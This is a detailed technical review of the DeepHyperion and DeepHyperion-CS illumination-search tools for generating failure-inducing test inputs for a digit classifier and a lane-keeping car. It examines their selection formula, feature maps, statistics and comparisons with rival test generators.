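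The fitness cap prevents C1 from repeatedly earning credit for ever more extreme failures in its own cell. A parent earns credit only for mutants that fill empty cells or improve cells where the search hasn't yet found a clear failure.

However, the score counts old attempts as much as recent ones, so it can be slow to change. An input with 40 successes in 50 attempts has a score of 0.80. If all the cells around it are now full and its next ten mutants fail, its score only falls to 0.67.

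DeepHyperion-CS sorts the inputs by score and picks a position in the list using a formula from Darrell Whitley's genetic algorithm GENITOR, rather than using the scores directly as probabilities. Ranking keeps the preference for good parents equally strong throughout the run, however widely the scores are spread. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, name this steady, controllable selection pressure as an advantage of ranking methods.

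Whitley's formula in its standard form is

index = N × (b − √(b² − 4(b − 1)r)) / (2(b − 1))

where N is the length of the list, r is a random number between 0 and 1, and b is the rank bias, a setting above 1 and at most 2. The journal paper and Zohdinasab's thesis both print it without the leading "b −" in the numerator. The full version appears in PostgreSQL's *geqo_selection.c*, part of a database program that uses a genetic algorithm to plan queries and whose developers adapted this code from Whitley's own.

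The term can also be derived. Let x be a position in the list, from 0 for the best input to 1 for the worst, and let the chance of selection fall in a straight line from b at the top to 2 − b at the bottom, where 1 is the average. In the analysis by Goldberg and Deb, the share of selections that goes to the inputs above position x is then

bx − (b − 1)x²

Setting this equal to r and solving the quadratic equation for x gives the standard formula, including the leading term.

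The experiments used a bias of 1.5. For a list of 100 inputs, a random number of 0 gives position 0, 0.5 gives position 38, and a number just below 1 gives the last position. The printed formula gives positions 150, 112 and 50 for the same three numbers. About 62% of draws would fall beyond the end of the list, so the program can't have used this formula, which is presumably a misprint.

The standard formula favours the beginning of the list, but both texts describe sorting the inputs in ascending order of score, which would put the least productive parents first. This contradicts the stated aim, so the order is probably another slip, unless the program counts from the other end.

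Zohdinasab and colleagues also write that a drop in score from 1.0 to 0.5 halves an input's chance of selection. With ranking, the effect depends on the other inputs' scores. If they are all below 0.5, the input stays at the top and its chance doesn't change.

The search only mildly favours highly ranked inputs. With a bias of 1.5, ranking makes the best input 1.5 times as likely as average to become a parent and the worst half as likely. The program uses ranking for only half of its selections and chooses the rest uniformly at random, so overall the best input is 1.25 times as likely as average, the worst is 0.75 times as likely, and the top half of the list supplies about 56% of the parents. The researchers chose these values after a few preliminary runs and don't report any experiment that varied them.

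### What the contribution score gained

As Zohdinasab explains in her thesis, the two tools differ only in how they select parents, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score. The researchers ran each tool 30 times on each pair of digit features and 10 to 20 times on each pair of road features. This comes to 90 hours per tool for the digits and 300 to 600 hours of simulated driving per tool for the roads.

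They compared the numbers of mapped misbehaviours and filled cells at the end of the runs. They also plotted both numbers against time and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is larger when a tool finds misbehaviours and fills cells earlier. For example, if one tool fills 200 cells at a steady rate over an hour and another fills 200 at a steady rate in the first half-hour, theאfaster tool's AUC for the hour is 50% larger.

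The table shows where DeepHyperion-CS did significantly better than DeepHyperion, with the effect size where the paper gives it. A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Axes | Mapped misbehaviours | Filled cells | AUC, misbehaviours | AUC, filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity and boldness | large | small | medium | large |
| Digits: rotation and boldness | large | large | large | large |
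| Digits: rotation and discontinuity | large | large | large | large |
| Roads: lane position and steering variation | medium | – | better, size not given | – |
| Roads: lane position and turn count | large | – | large | medium |
| Roads: steering variation and curvature | – | medium | – | – |

DeepHyperion-CS found more mapped misbehaviours for five of the six pairs and filled more cells for four. It was more efficient in 9 of the 12 AUC comparisons and not significantly worse in any.

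The effect sizes use the Vargha-Delaney statistic, which estimates how often a random run of one tool beats a random run of the other. A large effect means that one tool beats the other consistently, though perhaps by a small margin. If one tool found 205 failing cells in every run and the other found 200, the effect would be as large as possible. Something like this seems to have happened for discontinuity and boldness, where Zohdinasab and colleagues report a large effect for misbehaviours but describe the two tools' results as similar.

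The biggest gain was for rotation and discontinuity. DeepHyperion-CS found over 120 more mapped misbehaviours than DeepHyperion (up to 100 in the paper's summary) and filled almost twice as many cells. The AUC for misbehaviours was 65% larger, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the new tool is up to 65% more efficient. That figure comes from only one of the six feature pairs. Finding more failures overall also increases the AUC, so the figure doesn't mean that the tool reached the same result 65% faster.

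Much of the gain came from the region with rotation values below −60, where DeepHyperion-CS explored large parts that DeepHyperion had missed and found many new misbehaviours. A plausible explanation is that inputs at the edge of the filled area have empty cells next to them, so their mutants are often added to the map and their scores stay high. Inputs in the middle are surrounded by filled cells and lose priority, so the program spends more time at the edge.

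However, both pairs with consistently large gains include rotation, the least reliable of the digit axes. The classifier did mislabel the digits in those new cells, but some of those digits may not be tilted as the axis indicates.

The results for roads are weaker, partly because of how the researchers decided when to stop repeating the experiment. They did at least ten runs, then stopped as soon as the difference between the two tools became significant, the test had enough statistical power to make a missed difference unlikely, or they reached 20 runs. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%. The large effects for lane position and turn count are probably real, but the medium effects could be partly due to luck.

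This is unfortunate because efficiency matters most for roads. A developer who wants more failing digits can let the uniform search run for another hour. DeepHyperion-CS was clearly ahead of DeepHyperion after three minutes with rotation and boldness as the axes, and after eight minutes with rotation and discontinuity. DeepHyperion-CS was still filling new cells when the hour ended, though more slowly. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepHyperion would have caught up in a longer run.

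## How to read the map, and what it showed

With rotation and boldness as the axes, DeepHyperion found an average of about 7,300 failing digits per one-hour run. A 25-by-25 grid holds only 625 images, so the map of worst inputs leaves out most of what the search found. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore draw another map from the same runs, the misbehaviour probability map, which uses every input the search generated, including those it discarded.

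### Two maps from the same search

The map of worst inputs shows the worst input in each cell and marks it with a circle if it failed. The misbehaviour probability map shades each cell darker the larger the share of its inputs that failed. If 1 of the 200 digits in one cell fails and 18 of the 20 in another fail, both cells get a circle on the map of worst inputs. On the probability map, the first cell is almost white, at 0.5%, and the second is almost black, at 90%.

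A developer can use the shades to see where failures are frequent and the images to guess why. Blank cells aren't necessarily safe, because the search never generated an input there. DeepHyperion-CS later found many failures in cells that the original tool had left blank.

In the journal version, Zohdinasab and colleagues describe calculating the share of a cell's inputs that failed in each run, then averaging these shares over the runs. Every run counts equally, however few inputs it generated in the cell. If one run generated a single road there and the car failed on it, and another generated ten roads and the car failed on five, the average is 75%, although the car failed on only 6 of the 11 roads (55%). This keeps a run that generated many inputs in one cell from dominating the result, but it also gives a lot of weight to very small samples.

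### When a dark cell counts

If a cell contains only one input and that input failed, its misbehaviour probability is 1.0, but one input is very little evidence. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore put a dark border only around cells whose misbehaviour probability is above 0.8 and whose Wilson confidence interval has a lower end above 0.65.

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true proportion, given a limited sample. The lower end of Wilson's version is

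lower bound = (p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of inputs that failed, n is the number of inputs, and z depends on the confidence level. Neither paper states the level. The usual choice is 95%, for which z is 1.96.

With 9 failures in 10 inputs, the numerator is 0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267 = 0.825 and the denominator is 1.384, so the lower bound is about 0.60. The cell gets no border, even though 90% of its inputs failed. With 18 failures in 20 inputs, the failure share is the same, but the numerator is 0.900 + 0.096 − 0.163 = 0.833 and the denominator is 1.192. The lower bound rises to about 0.70, so the cell gets a border.

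| Failures | Inputs | Share | Lower bound | Border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.646 | no |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.676 | yes |
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.596 | no |
| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.699 | yes |
| 78 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.689 | no |

A cell therefore needs at least eight failures, and if even one input passes, it needs at least 13 inputs. A single road run rarely puts that many in one cell. With lateral position and steering variation as the axes, the conference version found 183 failing roads per run in about 53 cells, or between three and four per cell. The researchers presumably added up the inputs from all the runs to get n, but they don't say so. The formula also assumes that p is the share of those n inputs that failed, which generally differs from an average of separate shares.

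The formula also treats the inputs as independent, which is a more serious problem. DeepHyperion makes each new input by slightly changing an earlier one, so 18 failures in 20 could be one failing digit and 17 near-copies of it. In that case, the developer has seen only one distinct failure, and the interval is much too narrow. Repeating the search helps because each run draws its own seeds, but the digit runs all draw them from the same 892 test images. A stricter rule could require failures from several seeds.

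### Where the digit classifier failed

All three digit maps in the conference paper have several regions with a high probability of failure. On the map of rotation and boldness, the classifier was very likely to mislabel thin 5s that lean left. The failures that DeepHyperion-CS added at rotation values below −60 also appear to be left-leaning digits, because the assessors gave such digits negative ratings and the metric rises with the ratings. This inference is uncertain because the rotation metric matched the ratings poorly.

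On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the classifier had trouble with thin, broken strokes and with bold 5s that close into a loop. Neither axis measures whether a stroke closes, so an open 5 and a closed one with the same number of bright pixels can share a cell. The researchers used the map to find a group of bold digits that the classifier often got wrong, then noticed the closed loops by looking at the images.

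In the journal version, Zohdinasab and colleagues give continuous, thick digits as their example of a failure region, although their introduction emphasises thin strokes. Both can be right, because a classifier can fail at both ends of an axis. Bold 5s with loops, for instance, would count as continuous and thick. The failures on bold, unbroken digits are the more useful discovery, because they are harder to predict than failures on faint, broken ones.

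### Where the car left its lane

For the car, the conference paper describes two high-probability regions. One contains roads where the steering angle varied a lot and the car drove close to the edge of its lane. The other contains roads that had at least one very sharp turn and where the car also drove close to the edge.

The map of turn count and minimum radius, the only pair made up entirely of structural features, had no such region, even though the search found about 143 failing roads per run with these axes. Over ten runs, that is more than 1,400 failures on a map with a few hundred cells at most. Some cells must have contained many failing roads, so they probably also contained a fair number of roads that the car handled.

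Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may be more useful for describing the conditions that trigger a misbehaviour. Another possible explanation is that minimum radius separates sharp bends poorly, so a bend the car can just manage may share a cell with one it can't. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with turn count and maximum curvature, which replaced minimum radius. A structural map with better resolution might have shown a region after all.

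The empty result also changes how to read the small road map that opens the journal paper. On that map, sharp curves seem to cause the failures, but each circle requires only one failing road. The probability map, which has nearly the same two axes, suggests that the car handled many roads with equally sharp curves and as many turns, so something else about the road must matter too, such as what comes before the bend.

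### What the probability is a probability of

Zohdinasab writes in her thesis that the maps can indicate how likely a misbehaviour is for each combination of features. This is true only for the inputs that the search generates, which are far from a random sample of handwriting or roads.

One reason is that the search tends to make a dark cell darker. Once a cell holds a failing 5, every later digit bred from that cell is a slightly altered version of a failure, and many of those that land back in the cell will fail too. The share therefore depends on how long the search runs, how large the mutations are and how parents are picked, as well as on the classifier.

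Failures are much rarer in ordinary test data than in a bordered cell, where more than 80% of the generated 5s are mislabelled. A digit classifier of the same design, which the researchers trained for a later study, mislabelled 11 of the 5s in the MNIST test set, or 1.2%.

To get from the map to a failure rate in use, a developer would need to calculate

failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of real inputs in the cell × failure rate of real inputs in the cell)

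The map gives neither factor. If one real digit in 100,000 is thin, broken and tilted to the left, the cell for such digits can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if the classifier gets every one wrong. A pale grey cell in the middle of the map could easily add more. To find out, the developer would have to collect inputs from actual use, place them on the same grid and count the inputs and failures in each cell.

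A low share of failures in a cell is easier to trust than a high one. The search keeps the inputs that come closest to failure, so if it has generated hundreds of varied inputs in a cell and almost none failed, the system is probably fairly robust there. This conclusion holds only near the seeds the search started from.

For the car, the shares also depend on the lenient pass criterion. In the human-driver studies that Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed, a line crossing means any wheel touching a lane marking. By that standard, the same drives would produce more failures and a darker map.

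### An axis that contains the outcome

Both of the car's high-probability regions have mean lateral position (MLP) as an axis. In the journal version, Zohdinasab and colleagues note that roads with the same steering variation could end in failure or not, depending on lateral position. Lateral position therefore seems to account for much of the difference between failures and passes.

This is less informative than it sounds, because MLP and the fitness come from the same position data, so a failure changes the car's position on the axis.

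In an invented example, a car's position is recorded 100 times in a lane 4 metres wide. If the car stays 10 centimetres from the centre throughout, its average distance is 10 centimetres. If it drives the same way except in one bend, where it is 2.1 metres from the centre for 10 of the 100 positions, it leaves its lane and the average rises to 30 centimetres. The car drove close to the centre everywhere else, so the failure itself moved the drive to a different cell. Such moves fill the cells at the high end of the axis with failures.

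It is also unclear which end of the axis that is. The conference paper treats low MLP values as driving close to the edge, but this conflicts with its own definition of MLP, which matches the one in Jahangirova and colleagues. The journal version describes MLP as a measure of how close the car drives to the lane's margins, which could mean that either low or high values are close to the edge.

The axis on the journal paper's maps runs from 145 to 199, without a unit. If these values were centimetres from the centre of the lane, the car would have averaged nearly a metre and a half off-centre even on the roads it drove best, which is hard to believe of a network with such small steering errors. If they are centimetres from the edge of a lane 4 metres wide, 199 means the car was almost exactly in the middle, and 145 means it averaged 55 centimetres from the middle. This makes much more sense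 and fits the interpretation of low values in the conference paper, so the written definition is probably wrong. Only the tool's code could confirm this, since neither paper gives the lane's width.

On this reading, "close to the edge" is an exaggeration, because even at the bad end of the axis the car was on average well inside its lane and left it only at certain moments. A single failure can also greatly change a road's position on the map. The axis covers about 54 centimetres in up to 25 cells, so the 20-centimetre shift in the invented drive would move the road about nine cells.

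The region with a very sharp turn is more useful to a developer than the one with high steering variation, because the radius of a bend doesn't depend on how the car drives it. In the steering-variation region, both axes describe the driving, and a car that veers out of its lane and steers back will score badly on both, so the developer mostly learns that the car drove badly on the roads where it failed.

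One way to make a behavioural axis less circular is to measure it only up to a few seconds before the car leaves its lane, so that the failure can't affect the value. Another is to use steering variation without lateral position. The researchers paired steering variation with turn count in the conference paper and with curvature in the journal version, but neither text describes a high-probability region for those pairs. The claim that behavioural features characterise failures better therefore rests on two maps that both include lateral position.

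### Do the features explain a mistake?

The evidence described so far that the maps explain misbehaviour comes from their developers' own reading of them. In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (2023), Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella compared feature maps with two established methods of explaining a network's output and asked other people to judge the results.

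The other two methods each produce a heatmap that marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, such as a black image, and changes it into the real input in small steps. It measures how strongly each pixel affects the output at every step and adds up the effects. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by changing patches of an image, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The study calls these explanations low-level because they refer to individual pixels, patches or words, and calls features such as boldness high-level.

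The researchers collected 250 misclassified inputs for each of two networks, a digit classifier and a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. All the digits were 5s. Only 11 came from the MNIST test set, and test generators produced the other 239. All the reviews were positive ones misclassified as negative, and their features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

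A heatmap and a cell can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared how the methods group the inputs. Each feature map had five intervals per axis, and each filled cell counted as one group. A clustering program grouped similar heatmaps, using either the full heatmaps or versions that another program had reduced to two numbers each.

The similarity score then measures how well the groups match. For each group formed by one method, the researchers calculated the probability that two inputs drawn at random from it (with replacement) also belong to the same group under the other method. If three of a group's four inputs are together under the other method and the fourth is elsewhere, the probability is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. They averaged the results over all groups, repeated the calculation with the methods swapped and kept the higher average. A score of 1 means that every group from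 one method fits entirely inside a group from the other.

On average, the feature maps scored 0.65 against Integrated Gradients and 0.64 against LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider these values relatively low and conclude that the two kinds of explanation group the same failures differently.

The averages are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated groupings would score. For example, rotation alone scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the digits, the highest values in the study, but this may only mean that most of the 5s fell into one of the five rotation intervals. If 95% of the inputs are in one cell, even random groups will score about 0.9. The fairest comparison is probably between the two-feature digit maps and the reduced heatmaps, because both produce between 14 and 21 groups. That comparison gave scores of only 0.39 to 0.54, which supports the study's conclusion.

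A close match between the groups would have been surprising. The clustering program compares full heatmaps pixel by pixel, so two 5s with the same flaw in slightly different places can count as quite different. Boldness and discontinuity don't depend on where the flaw is on the digit.

The human judgements came from 48 questionnaires completed by software engineering researchers, 29 about digits and 19 about reviews. Each had ten questions. Each question showed one misclassified input with its feature values and the explanations from Integrated Gradients and LIME. Respondents chose as many of these as they considered possible reasons for the mistake, or none.

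| Chosen as a possible reason | Digits (290 answers) | Reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| None of them | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

Respondents rejected all three explanations in 28% of all answers. For the digits, "none" was the most frequent choice, and at most 13 of the 29 respondents accepted the feature values on any question. The feature values did better on the reviews, where a majority accepted them for five of the ten. One of these reviews contained more negative words than positive ones, which is an easy reason to accept. Even more respondents chose the Integrated Gradients explanation for that review, which highlighted the word "stupid".

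The clearest result for digits concerned a 5 whose upper part looked like a 9. The Integrated Gradients heatmap marked the pixels that rounded the shape on the left and closed the circle on the right. Of the 29 respondents, 23 chose the heatmap and only 5 chose the feature values. The closed circle is the same kind of flaw as the loops in the bold 5s, which the researchers had also found by looking at the images rather than the axes.

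Zohdinasab and colleagues describe the explanations as highly complementary, since respondents often accepted one kind and not the other. For the digits, respondents chose the feature values in 36 answers and Integrated Gradients in 58. Both totals include the 24 answers that chose both. If the choices were independent, about 21 answers would be expected to include both, so people who found one explanation convincing were about as likely as anyone else to accept the other. That is a reason to offer both, but feature values were the only convincing explanation in just 12% of the digit answers.

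The questionnaire is a rather harsh test of feature maps, because the respondents didn't see a map. They saw three feature values for one digit, without the neighbouring cells, the other images or the share of failures. A boldness value means little by itself, and the main advantage of a map is that a developer can compare cells. The study therefore shows that feature values are a weak explanation of a single misread digit, but it didn't test whether a whole map helps someone find a pattern in many misread digits.

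It also measured only whether an explanation seemed plausible. A person may accept a reason that had no effect on the network, or reject one that did. A developer can test a feature more directly. If she believes the classifier misread a 5 because the stroke was thin, she can thicken the stroke, leave the rest of the shape alone and run the classifier again.

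## What the maps found that other test methods missed

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested whether illumination search reveals failures that other methods miss by placing the inputs from several test generators on the same grids and counting the cells where each found failures. In the conference paper, DeepHyperion found failures in up to ten times as many cells as its rival on roads. The journal version also counted inputs that the rivals had generated and discarded, and there DeepHyperion kept its lead on digits but lost it on two of the three road maps. Neither paper includes a random generator, the simplest competitor.

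### Counting cells and measuring spread

Two of the scores, filled cells and mapped misbehaviours (cells with at least one failing input), are counts already used for DeepHyperion-CS. Finding 1,000 failures in a single cell adds no more to the mapped misbehaviours score than finding one.

The other two scores measure how far apart the cells are. For n cells, with d(i, j) as the Manhattan distance between cells i and j, they are

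average maximum sparseness = (sum over all i of the largest d(i, j)) / n

average sparseness = (sum of d(i, j) over all i and j with i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

The first score averages each cell's distance to the cell farthest from it, and the second averages the distances between all pairs. The conference paper used only the first. Zohdinasab and colleagues added the second in the journal version because a single remote cell can raise the first score a lot. They calculate both scores for the failing cells and again for all filled cells.

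Suppose a tool finds failures in cells A (1, 1), B (1, 2) and C (5, 4). The distance is 1 from A to B, 7 from A to C and 6 from B to C. The farthest cell is 7 away for A, 6 away for B and 7 away for C, so the average maximum sparseness is 20/3, or about 6.7. The average sparseness is 14/3, or about 4.7.

If the tool had missed the failure in B, both scores would have been 7. Finding an extra failure can therefore make a tool look worse, so the sparseness scores are useful mainly for comparing tools that reach similar numbers of cells.

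### The rival tools

AsFault is the only method in the comparison that searches purely for worst cases. It reports how often the car left its lane and on which stretches of road, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021).

DeepJanus, the frontier search tool, uses the same input models as DeepHyperion for both digits and roads, so any difference between the two tools comes from how they search. DeepJanus measures variety as the distance between inputs rather than between their map cells.

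DLFuzz changes the pixels of existing images to increase neuron coverage. It could be used only on digits, because changing one camera image doesn't change the road the car is driving on. Small pixel changes mostly leave a digit in the same cell, so one would expect DLFuzz to reach few cells.

The researchers gave the rival tools the same time budget as DeepHyperion and used the settings that had worked best in those tools' own papers.

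### A very large lead in the first comparison

The conference paper compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and DLFuzz. The table shows the average number of failing inputs per run, regardless of their position on the map.

| System | Tool | Axes | Failing inputs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion | rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion | discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
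| Digits | DeepHyperion | rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | none | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | none | 43 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion | lane position and turn count | 213 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion | lane position and steering variation | 183 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion | lane position and minimum radius | 161 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion | turn count and minimum radius | 143 |
| Roads | DeepHyperion | turn count and steering variation | 140 |
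| Roads | DeepJanus | none | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion found at least ten times as many failing digits as DLFuzz and at least 27 times as many failing roads as DeepJanus. Zohdinasab and colleagues give these totals to show that DeepHyperion's advantage doesn't depend on grid size.

A different problem with the totals is that they probably don't count the same thing for each tool. DeepHyperion's totals include the inputs it discarded, but DeepJanus's probably include only the inputs it returned at the end of a run. DeepJanus searches for the boundary between success and failure for ten hours, so it would be surprising if the car left its lane only five times in that search.

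DeepHyperion's total probably also includes many near-copies of the same failures. The number of failing cells is a better measure here because near-copies mostly share a cell.

DeepHyperion also found failures in far more cells than the other tools, with more than 100 failing cells on every digit map. On the map of rotation and boldness, it had over 250 more failing cells than the next best tool. It filled up to eight times as many cells as the other tools.

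On the best road map, which had lane position and steering variation as its axes, DeepHyperion found failures in 53.4 cells on average, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. DeepHyperion filled 111.8 cells in total, so almost half of them contained a failure.

On these behavioural axes, two almost identical roads can fall in different cells if the car steers slightly differently on them, so 53 failing cells may represent far fewer than 53 kinds of road. DeepHyperion averaged 10.5 failing cells on the least productive of the five road maps. DeepJanus found only 5.2 failures per run, so it averaged at most 5.2 failing cells on any map. DeepHyperion therefore averaged at least twice as many failing cells as DeepJanus on every road map, but its tenfold lead comes from one pair of behavioural axes.

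DeepHyperion's failures were also more widely spread on all three digit maps and on four of the five road maps. On the fifth road map, which used lane position and turn count, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

These scores favour DeepHyperion because it is the only one of the tools that tries to reach new cells. Judging tools by how many cells they fill makes sense if a developer wants a full map, but the number of failing cells is the more interesting result, since all the tools look for failures in some way.

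### Counting what the rivals threw away

The journal version gives two results for each competing tool. The "black box" result uses only the inputs that the tool returned at the end, and the "white box" result uses everything it generated during the run. The difference matters most for DeepJanus, which returns only a selection. AsFault returns everything it generates, so its two results are the same. DLFuzz returns all its failures but drops the images that the classifier got right, so its white-box result has more filled cells but the same number of failing cells.

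The white-box result is fairer because a developer could easily change DeepJanus to save every input and place it on a map.

For digits, the illumination search tools DeepHyperion-CS and the original DeepHyperion found failures in significantly more map cells than DeepJanus and DLFuzz, with large effect sizes. This held even when Zohdinasab and colleagues counted the discarded inputs. Both tools were ahead within three minutes, and DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells on each of the three maps.

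For digits, however, the tool's lead fell from up to eight times as many filled cells as its rivals in the conference paper to up to three times as many in the journal paper. Some of the drop must come from counting the discarded inputs, but the researchers also reran the experiment with a different version of the tool.

The results changed more for roads. On the map of lane position and steering variation, and on the map of steering variation and curvature, DeepHyperion-CS no longer found significantly more failing cells than DeepJanus, or found them significantly faster. It kept a clear lead only on the map of lane position and turn count.

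One of the two ties is on the pair of axes where the conference paper reported 53 failing cells against about 5. A tie in a significance test doesn't prove that the tools are equally good, especially with only 10 to 20 runs. The researchers also decided when to stop repeating the runs by comparing their own two tools, without checking whether they had enough data on DeepJanus. Even so, the test would very likely have detected a tenfold lead.

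DeepHyperion's counts of failing cells were also lower in the journal paper. Its chart for the road maps goes up only to 35 failing cells, and DeepHyperion-CS averaged more than 20 on its best map. But the counts in the two papers aren't strictly comparable, because the driving network and the axis ranges had both changed.

DeepHyperion-CS still filled significantly more cells than DeepJanus and AsFault on all three road maps, even counting the inputs that DeepJanus had discarded. On two of the maps, the clear benefit of illumination search was that it tested the car under more conditions, many of which the car handled. That helps a developer learn where the car is reliable, but it is a weaker result than finding failures that the other tool missed.

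On the same two maps, DeepJanus did better than DeepHyperion-CS on one measure. The failures it returned at the end were significantly more spread out. The researchers attribute this to DeepJanus returning only a few failing cells, which lay far apart. The same effect appeared in the invented example, where the tool scored higher without the failure in B.

### Why the AsFault result says little

AsFault found almost no failures in any run, but the experiment doesn't show that worst-case search is a poor way to test a lane-keeping car.

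To make AsFault's results comparable, the researchers had to replace its failure criterion with the one the other tools used. They also had to cut its roads into segments, because AsFault generates much longer roads than the other tools. One AsFault road could then fill several cells, but the car took longer to drive it, so AsFault tested fewer roads in ten hours.

Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that AsFault may be better suited to longer roads and higher speeds. This seems likely, because a car limited to about 25 kilometres per hour can drive most bends comfortably, and AsFault may have generated bends too gentle to cause trouble at that speed.

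AsFault also builds its roads differently, so the comparison changes both the search and the roads. A cleaner experiment would isolate the map's contribution by keeping DeepHyperion's road model and mutations but always selecting the roads with the lowest fitness, wherever they lie on the map. Neither paper includes such a test, so there is little direct evidence for driving that maps reveal failures that worst-case search misses. For digits, neither paper includes a pure worst-case search.

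### Failures that the training data didn't reveal

The journal paper also compares the maps with the data used to train the two networks. It uses two measures:

- Filled cell expansion (FCE) is the number of cells that the search filled and the training data left empty.
- Mapped misbehaviour expansion (MME) is the number of cells where the search found a failure and the training data contained none.

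Suppose the training data fill cells P and Q, and the network handles all of those inputs correctly. The search then fills P, Q, R and S, and finds failures in Q and R. FCE is 2, because R and S are new. MME is also 2, because Q and R contain failures. The failure in R is in a cell where the developer had no data, while the one in Q is in a cell that had looked safe.

Zohdinasab and colleagues report these two kinds of failing cell separately. The table gives the averages for DeepHyperion-CS.

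| Axes | Failing cells without training data | Failing cells where all training inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity and boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits: rotation and boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits: rotation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Roads: lane position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Roads: lane position and turn count | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Roads: steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

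The last column is the journal paper's best evidence that the search can reveal failures that ordinary data don't. With discontinuity and boldness as the axes, the classifier got every training image right in about 61 cells where it failed on a generated digit. The training data alone would have given a developer no reason to worry about those cells. However, the failures matter only if the generated digit is a legible 5.

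On the map of steering variation and curvature, every new failure was in a cell without training data, so the car seems to have coped with the combinations of these features that its training had covered.

This map is also the source of the claim that DeepHyperion-CS filled up to 200% more cells than the training data, or two new cells for every one already filled. The percentage makes the gain look larger than it is, because the driving network's training data came from only 20 roads. If each road counts as one input, they can fill at most 20 cells, so 200% more means at most 40 new cells after ten hours of simulated driving. The paper doesn't specify whether the network or the autopilot drove the training roads in this comparison. This matters because all three maps have at least one behavioural axis, so a road's cell can depend on which of them drove it.

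The numbers for rotation and boldness are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The two columns add up to about 39 cells, but DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells on every digit map. For both figures to be right, misclassified training images would have to occupy over 160 of the same cells. However, a classifier with 99.8% accuracy would misclassify only about 120 of the 60,000 training images. This comparison may have used a different grid.

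### How much of the map ordinary test images fill

*Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2026) compares the generated digits with the MNIST test set by counting how many of the 625 cells in a 25-by-25 grid each set fills.

| Axes | Test images | DeepHyperion-CS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 93 | 269 | 176 |
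| Rotation and boldness | 217 | 289 | 72 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 88 | 279 | 191 |

The test images filled between 14% and 35% of the grid, and the generated digits between 43% and 46%, but the two sets differ greatly in size. The paper doesn't report how many digits DeepHyperion-CS generated. Even on its least productive map, though, the original tool found more failing digits in an hour than the 892 5s in the test set, and it must have generated others that passed. A larger set of images would fill more cells even if they were all ordinary handwriting. Separating the effect of the search from the effect of quantity would require plotting the number of filled cells against the number of inputs for both sets.

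The two sets aren't independent either. DeepHyperion-CS starts from 800 images of the digit 5 taken from the same test set, which already fill most of the test set's cells. It was therefore very unlikely to fill fewer cells than the test set. The last column of the table is roughly the number of cells that an hour of mutation added to those filled by the starting images.

The search added far more cells on the two maps that have discontinuity as an axis, which were also the ones the test images left emptiest. Compared with the training data, too, it found over 100 new failing cells on each of these maps and only about 20 on the map without discontinuity. People rarely write a 5 in widely separated pieces, so ordinary data contain few examples, but a program that moves points on the outline can produce them easily.

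The search therefore seems to have found mainly broken digits that the MNIST dataset lacks. These failures matter to a developer whose scanner produces faint or interrupted strokes, but much less to one whose inputs look like MNIST.

Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that a map with many filled cells isn't necessarily good, because similar inputs can end up scattered over many cells if a feature is poorly measured. They were discussing features taken from a badly trained network, but the point applies equally to rotation, whose formula matched the human ratings poorly.

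### Would random inputs have done as well?

DeepHyperion already uses a random generator to make the starting roads for each run. The researchers could have run that generator for the full ten hours and placed the results on the same map. For digits, they could have mutated randomly chosen test images for an hour under the same validity rules, without using the map to choose which mutated images to keep.

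Without these tests, DeepHyperion's lead over DeepJanus is hard to interpret, because a sophisticated search isn't always better than random sampling at covering failures. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) examined the family of methods that includes DeepJanus. These methods score each input on several measures and look for the Pareto front, the set of inputs that no other input beats. One input beats another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest.

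One of the systems in the study parks a car automatically while a pedestrian crosses its path. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. It looks for scenarios in which the car passes close to the pedestrian at high speed. Suppose the car passes 0.5 metres from the pedestrian at 2 metres per second in one scenario, and 0.6 metres away at 1.5 metres per second in another. Both may be failures, but the search will eventually discard the second because the car is closer and faster in the first.

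Sorokin and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. With two scores, the failures usually fill an area, and the Pareto front is only a line along its edge. A search that reaches the front will therefore leave most of the area uncovered.

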